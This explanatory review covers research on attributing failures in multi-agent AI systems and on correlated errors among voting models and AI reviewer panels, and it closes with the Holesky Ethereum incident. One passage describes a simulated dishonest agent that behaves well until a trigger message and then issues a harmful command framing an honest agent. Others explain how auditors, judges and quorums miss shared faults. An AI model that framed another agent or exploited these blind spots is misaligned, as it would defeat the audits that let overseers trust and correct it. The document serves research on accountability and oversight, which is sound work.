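When several AI agents fail at a shared task, someone has to work out which agent caused the failure, even if their log is complete and truthful. Reading a long log by hand is slow, so researchers have mostly tried using a language model, called a judge, to do this.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to the responsible agent and step, built from 184 failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best judging method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Random guessing in a nine-step log would find the right step about 11% of the time.

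### Following an error back to its source

An agent's error often becomes visible only after another agent has used the faulty output. Suppose a search agent copies the wrong population figure from a web page at step 2, and a second agent correctly divides a budget by that figure at step 3. The absurd result first appears at step 3, so a judge that reads the raw log may blame the second agent.

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai et al., 2026) describes a method in which a language model first turns the log into a graph. Each node records what an agent received and produced in one action, and each link shows what a later action took from an earlier one. The judge then starts from a suspicious node and follows the links backwards, checking them against the log, until no earlier action explains the error. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge,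 this raised accuracy at identifying the exact step of the error from 46.4% to 55.2% on the shorter logs in Who&When. The method helps most when the error comes late. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on errors at step 5 or later rose from 10.8% to 40.5%.

Long logs remain difficult. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, shorten them by showing the judge full details only of steps that seem connected to the final result, for instance because one agent handed work to another or the same unusual number appears in both. They tested this on Who&When and on LongRCA, a newer benchmark of 1,140 much longer logs. The judges in this table did not know the correct answer to the original task:

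| Logs | Average length | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled systems (Bakish and colleagues) | 8.7 steps | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems (Bakish and colleagues) | 51.6 steps | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| LongRCA (Luo and colleagues) | 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the correct answers to the tasks, it identified the agent at fault in 69.6% of all Who&When logs and the exact step in 46.2%. *DeFA* (2026), a method that connects each step to its sources and effects, located the exact step in up to 52.7% of multi-agent failures.

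A developer can use results like these to decide where to look first. But a judge that names the wrong agent in three cases out of ten is a poor basis for punishing anyone. In PeerReview, by contrast, valid evidence never implicates a correct node.

### Disputed labels and planted errors

Some of the judges' answers that benchmarks count as wrong may be defensible. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts annotated 289 failure logs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code, so they blame different steps. A judge that picks one of these steps gets no credit if the benchmark's annotator picked the other. The paper concludes that models are much better at this task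 than the early scores suggested.

Researchers can avoid such disputes by planting the errors themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to *Who&When*, contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. Its developers replayed a successful run up to a certain step and inserted an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept the new run only if the error made it fail. Judges do much better on this benchmark. *DeFA* reports that even a judge that goes through the log one step at a time finds the exact step of the error in 66–72% of the text runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent runs because scores on them are close to the maximum.

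However, planting an error can leave clues that let a detector find it without recognizing the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at each step in isolation, so it can't notice that a step contradicts an earlier one. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent that plays text-based games, while GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 58.8%. In all but one of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped immediately after the error because of how the developers had planted it. Judges fine-tuned on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning, compared with at most 9 points for judges without this training.

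The same problem affects AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted errors with natural ones, which agents made on their own. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of all the errors, but the classifier found 20% of the natural ones and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find natural ones.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) does not use labels. The judge proposes a correction to one step and gets credit if the run succeeds when replayed with that correction. This suits developers, who can use any correction that works. It is less useful for assigning blame, because the step that is easiest to correct may not be where the failure began. If a checking agent could have caught the search agent's wrong population figure, correcting the checker would also make the run succeed.

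### When the auditor reads the agents' suspicions

If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no shared log, only a report from each agent. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain in which six agents respectively certified the raw materials, made the product, inspected it, shipped it, received it at a warehouse, and received it at a shop. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent saw only what its own company would see, then reported whether it had noticed a problem, what the problem was, and at which step it suspected the defect had entered. Another language model acted as auditor and tried to identify from these reports where the defect had entered.

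In 95% of cases, the auditor chose one of the steps the agents had suspected. In 59.5% of the runs with GPT-4.1 Mini used as the agents, no agent named the true origin. The auditor found it in only 4.1% of those runs, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. When the same auditor read the raw documents from those runs instead of the reports, it found the origin 60.3% of the time.

To find out why, Arslan deleted a single clause from the reports, the one stating the suspected origin, and left everything else unchanged. This table shows how often the auditor found the true origin:

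| Model playing the agents | Had any agent named the true origin? | Suspicions included | Suspicions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

Deleting the suspicions helps when they are wrong and hurts when they are right, so its overall effect depends on how reliable the agents are. For GPT-4.1 Mini, deletion helps overall if the agents miss the true origin in more than about 26% of runs, and they missed it far more often than that. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the threshold is about 25%. Its agents missed the origin in 27% of runs, and deleting their suspicions made almost no difference overall.

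Wrong suspicions mislead stronger auditors too. When the GPT-4.1 Mini agents' suspicions were wrong, GPT-5 found the fault's true origin in 5% of cases with the suspicions and 28% without them. Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 13.5% of cases with them and 52.5% without. In a second simulation, of companies that build and test software together, deleting the suspicions helped even more when they were wrong and did no measurable harm when they were right.

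Arslan originally tested whether agents that share responsibility raise fewer alarms as more companies join the chain, and found no such effect. The deletion test was a follow-up, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the repeats with stronger auditors and in the software setting followed plans fixed in advance, and wrong suspicions caused harm every time.

The auditor also acted on false alarms. It accused nobody in 7,996 defect-free runs where every agent stayed silent. But when an agent wrongly reported a problem, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. PeerReview's nodes, by contrast, ignore any accusation without valid evidence.

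### How AUDITA calculates responsibility

*AUDITA* replaces the judge's opinion with a calculation. It requires a system that an auditor can replay, and works as follows:

1. Every agent signs its messages. Each message cites the earlier messages that the agent is acting on and states what effect it should have. By citing a message, an agent admits that it acted because of it.
2. The operator defines the bad outcome as a condition that can be checked in the record, such as a robot coming too close to a person. *AUDITA* follows the citations back from that outcome to collect every message that may have contributed.
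3. It discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome.
4. It searches the remaining messages for the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the outcome. A required message that nobody sent, such as an emergency halt, also counts as a possible cause.
5. It reruns the incident with each of these changes. It reports a cause only if the change makes the outcome sufficiently less likely.
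6. For each party, it reports separately which duties applied, whether the party breached them, how far this party's conduct caused the outcome, and how much harm resulted.

The degree of responsibility is

*ρ* = 1 / (|*X*| + |*W*|)

where |*X*| is the number of messages or omissions that would have to change, and |*W*| is the number of others that have to stay as they actually were for the change to make a difference. If changing one message would have been enough, its author's responsibility is 1. If two commands were each sufficient to cause the harm, both would have to change, so each has a responsibility of ½. These degrees are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

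Suppose a worker opens the door of a robot enclosure and a robot arm hits him. Controllers A and B had both ordered the arm to move, and either order alone would have moved it. The rules forbid a controller to order a move if its latest door reading is "open". A's reading was "open", but B's was still "closed" because of a network delay. Controller C, whose reading was "open", ordered a different arm to move, but that arm was locked for maintenance. A supervisor program should have sent a halt when the door opened, but didn't.

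| Party | Breached its duty? | Responsibility for the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | Yes | ½ |
| Controller B | No | ½ |
| Controller C | Yes | 0 |
| Supervisor | Yes | 1 |

*AUDITA* treats a party as culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the outcome. Here, A and the supervisor meet both conditions. B helped cause the injury but broke no rule, while C broke a rule but caused no harm. A judge that must name one culprit can't express any of these distinctions.

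### Accidents with no culprit

Du and Chen tested their method, *AUDITA*, on a group of agents solving school maths problems. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. They planted faults and calculated each method's error by adding up the differences between the responsibility it assigned to each agent and the true figure. The error was 0.159 for *AUDITA*, which was not given the correct answers, and 0.589 for a language model judge.

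The main reason for the gap is that the judge blames a single agent, while 95–98% of the failures had two causes: a solver gave a wrong answer, and the aggregator didn't prevent the failure by combining the answers correctly, as it was supposed to. But the researchers calculated the true figures using the same theory of responsibility that underlies *AUDITA*. Someone who thinks that only the solver is to blame would give the judge a better score. A rival method that also spreads responsibility, by averaging how much difference each agent makes in various combinations with the others, had an error of 0.223. It beat *AUDITA* in a test with the smallest model.

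The advantage also depends on being able to rerun the incident. Incidents in the Who&When logs can't be rerun, and on these a reduced version of *AUDITA* named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41–51% for judges using the same model.

The researchers also built CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot incidents based on 42 public accident records. Nobody was at fault in 300 of the incidents, and *AUDITA* assigned no blame in any of them. The language model judges named someone every time, even though their instructions explicitly allowed the answer "NONE".

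This seems to conflict with Arslan's result, in which the auditor accused nobody when there was no defect and no alarm. But Arslan had told the auditor that there might not be a defect. In an earlier version of the instructions, Arslan had stated that someone had introduced one, and the auditor accepted this in 62% of the defect-free runs with GPT-4.1 Mini and 83% with Claude Haiku 4.5. An accident may have a similar effect on a judge, since something has obviously gone wrong.

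Judges also tend to overlook parties that did nothing. In 74 simulated incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the required halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67–100% of runs unless the researchers listed the silent supervisor as a suspect. *AUDITA* traced every incident to the missing halt alone. The researchers had defined every duty and recorded every message in these simulations, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a real factory.

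A real factory would probably leave gaps in the record. In a test where 31% of the agents' coordination moved to channels that *AUDITA* could not monitor, its verdicts left out some of the responsibility but did not blame anyone innocent. The calculation time also doubles with each additional possible cause, and is already a second for an incident with about eight.

### Honest errors and broken duties

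An agent can become a cause of harm without doing anything wrong, and a dishonest agent can deliberately make this happen to another. Suppose a dishonest agent behaves well until it receives a routine message from a particular honest agent, then issues a harmful command that cites the message. The harm would not have happened without the message, so the honest agent is one of its causes. In 600 simulated attacks of this kind, the honest agent's responsibility rose to 1 every time, but *AUDITA* never found it culpable and always identified the dishonest agent.

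Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, an agent can be found culpable only if its own signed conduct violated one of its duties. They also prove that a culprit can't clear itself by destroying evidence. If messages are missing, *AUDITA* lists them with their authors and gives a range for the culprit's responsibility. The top of that range never falls below the original figure.

The same protection means that no agent is found culpable for some harmful mistakes. Suppose a solver misreads a maths problem, reasons consistently from the misreading, and gives the wrong answer. The solver made an honest error but met its duty to give the answer that followed from its own working, so *AUDITA* can report it as a cause of the failure but not as culpable.

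A stricter duty, such as "give the right answer", would make the solver culpable, but the auditor would have to solve the problem to check compliance. Du and Chen prove that wherever an agent can follow its duties and still make a mistake, no standard based only on the agent's messages and inputs can both clear all dutiful conduct and catch every harmful error. Such a standard would have to clear the solver because it did its duty, and also condemn it because its wrong answer caused harm.

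Whoever writes the duties therefore has a lot of influence over who gets blamed. When the researchers kept the facts of each incident the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the findings of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. In the robot accident, B is innocent because the rules required it only to consult its latest door reading. If they had also required the reading to be less than a second old, B would have been culpable for giving the same order.

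## How often do redundant AI components fail together?

Tracing an error to one agent is difficult, so developers often try to outvote errors instead. Researchers call a majority vote among copies of one model "self-consistency". *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) calls it one of the most widely used ways to improve a trained model's answers. Developers also use panels of different models, for example to grade other models' work or approve an agent's actions.

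Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a version of this in 2016, in which three copies of an agent discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote on the proposals. If each copy goes wrong independently with a small probability ε, at least two of the three go wrong with probability about 3ε², so a 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%. Christiano considered a reduction like this roughly the best case, because the good copies also have to agree on which proposals are good.

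Voting also requires that each copy is usually right. On a question that each copy gets wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three independent copies will be wrong 65% of the time. If the copies all go wrong on the same questions, voting corrects none of their errors.

### What shared errors do to a vote

If three voting copies each err on 2% of tasks and their errors are independent, at least two of them err on the same task about 0.12% of the time (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³).

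Now suppose that half of each copy's errors are shared. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes a simple model of this situation, in which some tasks defeat every copy at once and the copies fail independently on the rest. Here, 1% of tasks defeat all three copies. On the other 99%, each copy errs with probability 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01%, which accounts for the other half of its errors. If copies that fail together give the same wrong answer, the vote's error rate is

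0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.0101² × 0.9899 + 0.0101³) ≈ 1.03%

In 10,000 tasks, one copy makes 200 errors. A three-way vote makes about 12 if the errors are independent and 103 if half of them are shared. Adding more copies removes only three of those 103, because every copy gets the other 100 tasks wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes the majority result. This masks bugs as long as the teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

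Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

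Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification caused neither mistake, and programs from both universities had faults in common.

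Supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings, and Knight and Leveson defended them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested one small application and had originally concluded only that voting may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures.

### Copies of one model

The students had different educations, but copies of a model have the same training and differ only in the random sampling used to generate their text.

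*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports a case in which voting among three runs of a Gemini model lowered the score. The runs answered questions about things a video implies without showing. Their majority answer scored 77.38, compared with 78.54 for a single ordinary call. On the questions the model got wrong, at least two of the runs tended to misread the video in the same way, such as by counting somebody twice because they appeared in two shots.

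*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each copy different instructions on competition mathematics, telling some to begin with small cases and others to work backwards, for example, but this did not help. Letting the model reason before it answers has mixed effects. According to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors*, wrong answers then match each other more often, which makes them harder to outvote. But the model is also wrong less often, so the set of problems where this matters is 2.7 times smaller.

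Chen measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. It was 0.80 between samples from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. With three answers each, the group of different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the group of samples from one model.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula that shows what such correlations could do to a vote. If each copy errs with probability ε and the correlation is ρ, a three-way vote errs with probability ρε + (1 − ρ)(3ε² − 2ε³). For the copy that errs on 2% of tasks, this gives:

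| Correlation | Three-way vote errs on | Vote of very many copies errs on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.12% | Almost 0% |
| 0.42 (different models) | 0.91% | 0.84% |
| 0.80 (copies of one model) | 1.62% | 1.60% |

These figures are only illustrative, because Chen measured the correlations on harder questions. They also assume that errors are either fully shared or fully independent, and Anchan and Sen point out that the same correlation can arise in other ways. Suppose the copies are always right on 96% of tasks, and on the other 4% each independently has an even chance of being wrong. Each copy still errs on 2% of tasks, and the correlation is about 0.49, the same as when half the errors are shared. But a three-way vote is wrong on half of that 4%, or 2% of all tasks, so it is no better than a single copy.

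But if wrong answers vary, voting works better than the formula suggests. A correct answer with two votes out of five can still win if the three wrong answers are all different.

### Mixing different models

N-version programming takes little work now that language models can write any number of versions of a program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed a few basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. They counted a vote as reliable on a problem only if the majority of the voting programs passed every test.

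Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for five. To separate the effect of shared failures from the quality of the programs, the researchers calculated how much voting would have improved reliability if failures had been independent, and what share of that improvement it actually achieved. With five programs, the shares were:

| What the researchers varied | All five the same | At least two different |
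|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped far more than changing the language or the prompt, but voting still achieved less than half of the possible improvement. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs and found that different-looking failures often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall features of a grid, such as its size, and ignored how its contents were arranged. Most of the twelve models were small or old, so the exact shares may not apply to the best current ones.

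Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

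Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. However, they measured whether programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. The stronger models in the code study may have overlapped less because they avoided simple mistakes that several weaker ones made. It is therefore unclear whether shared errors will become more or less of a problem as models improve.

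### Does a panel beat its best member?

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, below the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often missed the right answer. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

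The researchers attribute the vote's poor result to these shared errors, but the models' unequal ability must also have contributed. The weakest model, which scored only 0.577, had as many votes as the strongest. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a reasonable choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. If *n* models have an average error correlation of ρ, the number is

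*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The models' average correlation was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators disagreed on many items.

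*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt, to check product data for online shops. It estimated that the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every one of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

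Choosing panel members for their diversity also brings modest gains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that panels chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks tested. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, wrong majority answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100 questions. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, came on Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse panels also gave slightly fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether someone can deal with the unanswered questions.

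### Why lower correlation may not be enough

Two models can have less correlated errors and still miss almost as many mistakes together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 openly available models and measured how often both accepted the same false claim. If the models accept a fraction *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept

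*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers it to 4.2%.

The researchers measured a similarly small benefit from diversity. They used simple classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, this rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer choosing a second model to check the first should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

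Correlations between pairs are also a poor guide to how often a whole panel fails. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations predicted only about 2%. Voting, or any other method of choosing among their answers, could therefore have scored at most 94.8%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

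Multiple-choice tests also make joint failure look rarer than it would be in ordinary use, because a large panel will usually include at least one lucky guess. On 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model always chose the right answer. When the models had to answer the same questions in their own words, there were 10 that every model got wrong.

### Different models, one corrupted source

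Even models with nothing in common can fail together if they read the same false information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) considers groups of AI reviewers that must approve risky operations, such as shutting down a copy of a database. If the reviewers all check the same outdated monitoring data, they may all approve a shutdown that current data would rule out.

He and Yu measure this weakness with the *structural epistemic cut*, the smallest number of root faults that can reach enough reviewers to approve an action. A root fault is an original cause, such as a corrupted document, a broken tool or a reviewer's own mistake. Suppose five reviewers, A to E, vote on the shutdown, and three approvals are enough:

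| Where the reviewers get their data | Structural epistemic cut |
|---|---|
| A, B and C share one source; D and E each have their own | 1 |
| A and B share one source, C and D share another; E has its own | 2 |
| Every reviewer has a separate source | 3 |

In the top row, reviewers A, B and C share one source, so a single fault there can produce the three approvals needed for the shutdown. Adding reviewers D and E, each with their own source, doesn't help if three approvals are still enough. Requiring four approvals raises the cut to 2, because a fault would also have to reach D or E. Replacing the models behind A, B and C with models from three different companies leaves the cut at 1, because they still share a source.

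Under He and Yu's assumptions, an unsafe approval takes at least as many faults as the cut. A vote with a low cut can still succeed, because a reviewer may notice that the data is out of date. He and Yu support the theory with proofs and simulations, and have published 120 tasks for testing it on real models.

The result also depends on which faults someone thought to list. If a decision needs approval from two reviewers who use different data services, the cut may appear to be 2, but it falls to 1 when an engineer discovers that both services read from the same database. Similarly, five copies of one model with five separate data sources have a cut of 3 if the list covers only faults in the data and individual reviewers' mistakes, but a cut of 1 if it also includes a flaw in the model.

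## What does blame achieve when every copy fails together?

Suppose five copies of one model approve a dangerous operation because of a flaw in the model. An auditor with complete signed logs can establish what each copy read, how it voted and when. But all five did the same thing for the same reason, so the auditor has no grounds for singling out any of them.

### When nobody has broken a rule

An auditor proves a node faulty by showing that it departed from its protocol. In PeerReview the proof is a log that no correct node could have produced, and in an accountable voting protocol it is usually a pair of contradictory signatures. A node that follows its protocol but arrives at a wrong answer produces neither kind of proof.

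*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a group of AI validators that fail together. An operator asks to upgrade a software account from read-only to write access on a live system. Every validator receives the same request, policy and evidence. Each proves its identity, answers on time and signs a single vote. A quorum approves the change, although it crosses a boundary meant to isolate parts of the system from each other. The quorum is "honest" only in the sense that its members followed the voting protocol.

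He and Yu call a wrong judgment of this kind an epistemic fault. Scattered errors by validators may block a valid request, but they can't get an invalid one approved. The danger arises when enough validators make the same error about the same request.

Accountable voting protocols don't detect a failure shared by every copy, because no votes contradict each other. Every copy ends up with the same wrong decision and a valid set of signatures for it.

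No better way of counting votes would help, as He and Yu prove by comparing two situations with identical votes, signatures and evidence. The account should have write access in one but not in the other. A rule based only on the record must give the same verdict in both, so if it ever approves anything, it can approve something wrong. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov used the same type of argument to show that some faults are undetectable.

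Adding validators with the same flaw doesn't make a vote safer. A vote is safe only if it requires more approvals than the number of validators that could wrongly approve the same request. If all of them could, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

He and Yu conclude that a guarantee of correct decisions needs something besides agreement. This could be a program that can decide whether a request is valid, a trusted verifier, separate evidence, or a tested limit on how many validators will make the same mistake. *AUDITA*'s limit theorem, which concerns agents that fulfill their duties and still cause harm, supports a similar conclusion.

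### Replaying the mistake

Suppose a company uses three copies of a model to read invoices and schedule payments. An American supplier's invoice is due on "03/04/2026", meaning 4 March. The model tends to put the day first, so all three copies read it as 3 April. The vote is unanimous, and the company pays 30 days late.

An auditor now replays one copy's work with the same weights, prompt and random seed. The replay also gives 3 April and every hash matches, so the copy passes. It also passes checks that tolerate rounding errors, and a refereed dispute like Verde's never begins.

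PeerReview has the same weakness when its reference implementation has a bug, but with ordinary software someone can in principle write a second program from the specification. A language model has no specification separate from its weights.

An exact reference can prove that a copy deviated, but it will miss errors that it shares with the copies. The auditor could instead use a different model as the reference, which may reveal those errors. If that model reads the date as 4 March, the discrepancy is only grounds for suspicion, because none of the copies was supposed to run that model and it could itself be wrong. Somebody still has to ask the supplier which date is correct.

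### How responsibility thins out

Even if no copy broke a rule, each one helped to cause the late payment. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility on which *AUDITA* bases its own formula. For a cause of an outcome, it is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this one alone made the difference. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

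Their main example is an election that one candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. If one voter switched sides, the winner would not change. But if five others had already switched, the result would be 6–5, and this voter's switch would change the winner. So *k* is 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the real result had been 6–5, each of the six people who voted for the winner would have a responsibility of 1.

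The three copies that misread the invoice voted 3–0, so changing any one vote would not have changed the result. If one copy had answered correctly, the vote would have been 2–1, and either of the other two would have been decisive. So *k* is 1, and each copy's responsibility is 1/2.

The model's habit of putting the day first is different. If the weights had been free of it, all three copies would have answered correctly, and nothing else would have had to change. Its responsibility is therefore 1, however many copies vote:

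| Copies that all give the same wrong answer | Other copies that must change first (*k*) | Responsibility of each copy | Responsibility of the shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 11 | 5 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 101 | 50 | 1/51 | 1 |

As in *AUDITA*, these degrees are not shares of a total. Those of the eleven voters add up to 11/6.

Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the measure to judge how well a system tolerates faults. A component with a responsibility of 1 for an outcome is critical to it, so a designer should try to keep every component's responsibility low. By this standard, the copies' low values indicate successful redundancy, and the weights' value of 1 shows that the system has no redundancy there.

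An auditor will find that responsibility of 1 only by including the weights in the analysis. Chockler and Halpern warn that the choice of variables in a causal model may not be obvious. A log of the copies' messages has entries for each copy but usually none for what they share. In the invoice case, *AUDITA* would give each copy a responsibility of 1/2 and would omit the weights unless someone added them.

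The copies' error may also have several shared causes. If the company's prompt had mentioned that the supplier was American, the copies might have read the date correctly despite the habit in the weights. In that case, the missing detail also has a responsibility of 1, and the developer and the company could each truthfully say that the other could have prevented the error.

### What happened on Holesky

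In February 2025, a failure like this hit Holesky, a test network where Ethereum developers tried out upgrades before applying them to the main network. Each validator relies on one program to handle voting and another, the execution client, to check the transactions in each block. Five separate teams had each written an execution client.

After the Pectra upgrade on 24 February, execution clients had to recognise deposits made to an address that differs between networks. According to *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025), three clients (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) had the wrong address for Holesky. Some used the main network's address, while others had none and defaulted to a string of zeros. When somebody made a deposit, these three clients accepted an invalid block that the other two, Erigon and Reth, rejected.

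The three clients came from different teams and did not all have the same wrong address, but they failed together because their common specification, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, gave the address only for the main network. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* (2025) reports that the Besu team traced the error to this omission, and that nobody had a way to check whether different clients used the same settings.

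Most validators ran one of the three faulty clients. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective* reports that the company's own validators, which held about 6% of the network's stake, all used Geth, one of the three. Within an hour of the upgrade, 65% of the stake had voted for the invalid chain. That share then reached 71%, more than the two-thirds needed to approve a checkpoint.

The signed votes proved which validators had backed the invalid chain, but those validators had not cast conflicting votes, so Ethereum's rules gave no grounds for slashing them.

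Validators on the invalid chain became liable to slashing only if they tried to correct their mistake. Suppose checkpoint 100 was the last one that both chains shared, and 101 was the first on the invalid chain. A validator running Geth accepted 101 and cast a vote linking it to 102. Its operator then fixed the software and moved the validator to the valid chain, where validators had not approved any checkpoint since 100. Its next vote there might link 100 to 110. That link would surround the earlier one from 101 to 102, which is a slashable offence.

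By the time ChainSafe learned of the bug, all the validators it had run since the network's launch were in this position. They could stay on the invalid chain without committing a slashable offence, or return to the valid one by signing votes that would be evidence against them. Validators normally run protective software that refuses to sign such votes, so operators who wanted to help had to turn it off. The *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* also use this software as a check, because a validator that could vote on the valid chain with the protection on had probably never voted for the invalid one.

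Some operators did more good by not voting, which Ethereum normally penalises. The team behind Lighthouse, another voting program, shut down its validators early to keep the invalid chain from becoming final, and ChainSafe followed at 23:24. An unrelated bug had already kept 5–6% of the stake offline, and ChainSafe thinks this may have helped too.

An auditor who replayed the block on Geth would have cleared every validator that accepted it, while one using Reth would have faulted them. A vote among the five clients would have gone three to two for the wrong answer. The actual address of the deposit contract on Holesky settled the question, and that address didn't depend on how many clients agreed.

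Sigma Prime, the company that develops Lighthouse, reports in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that developers identified the wrong address within an hour. They soon released a patch for the faulty clients. But the votes already cast for the invalid chain still counted, and many nodes kept following that chain because it had an approved checkpoint. Sigma Prime added a setting that made Lighthouse ignore the bad block and everything built on it.

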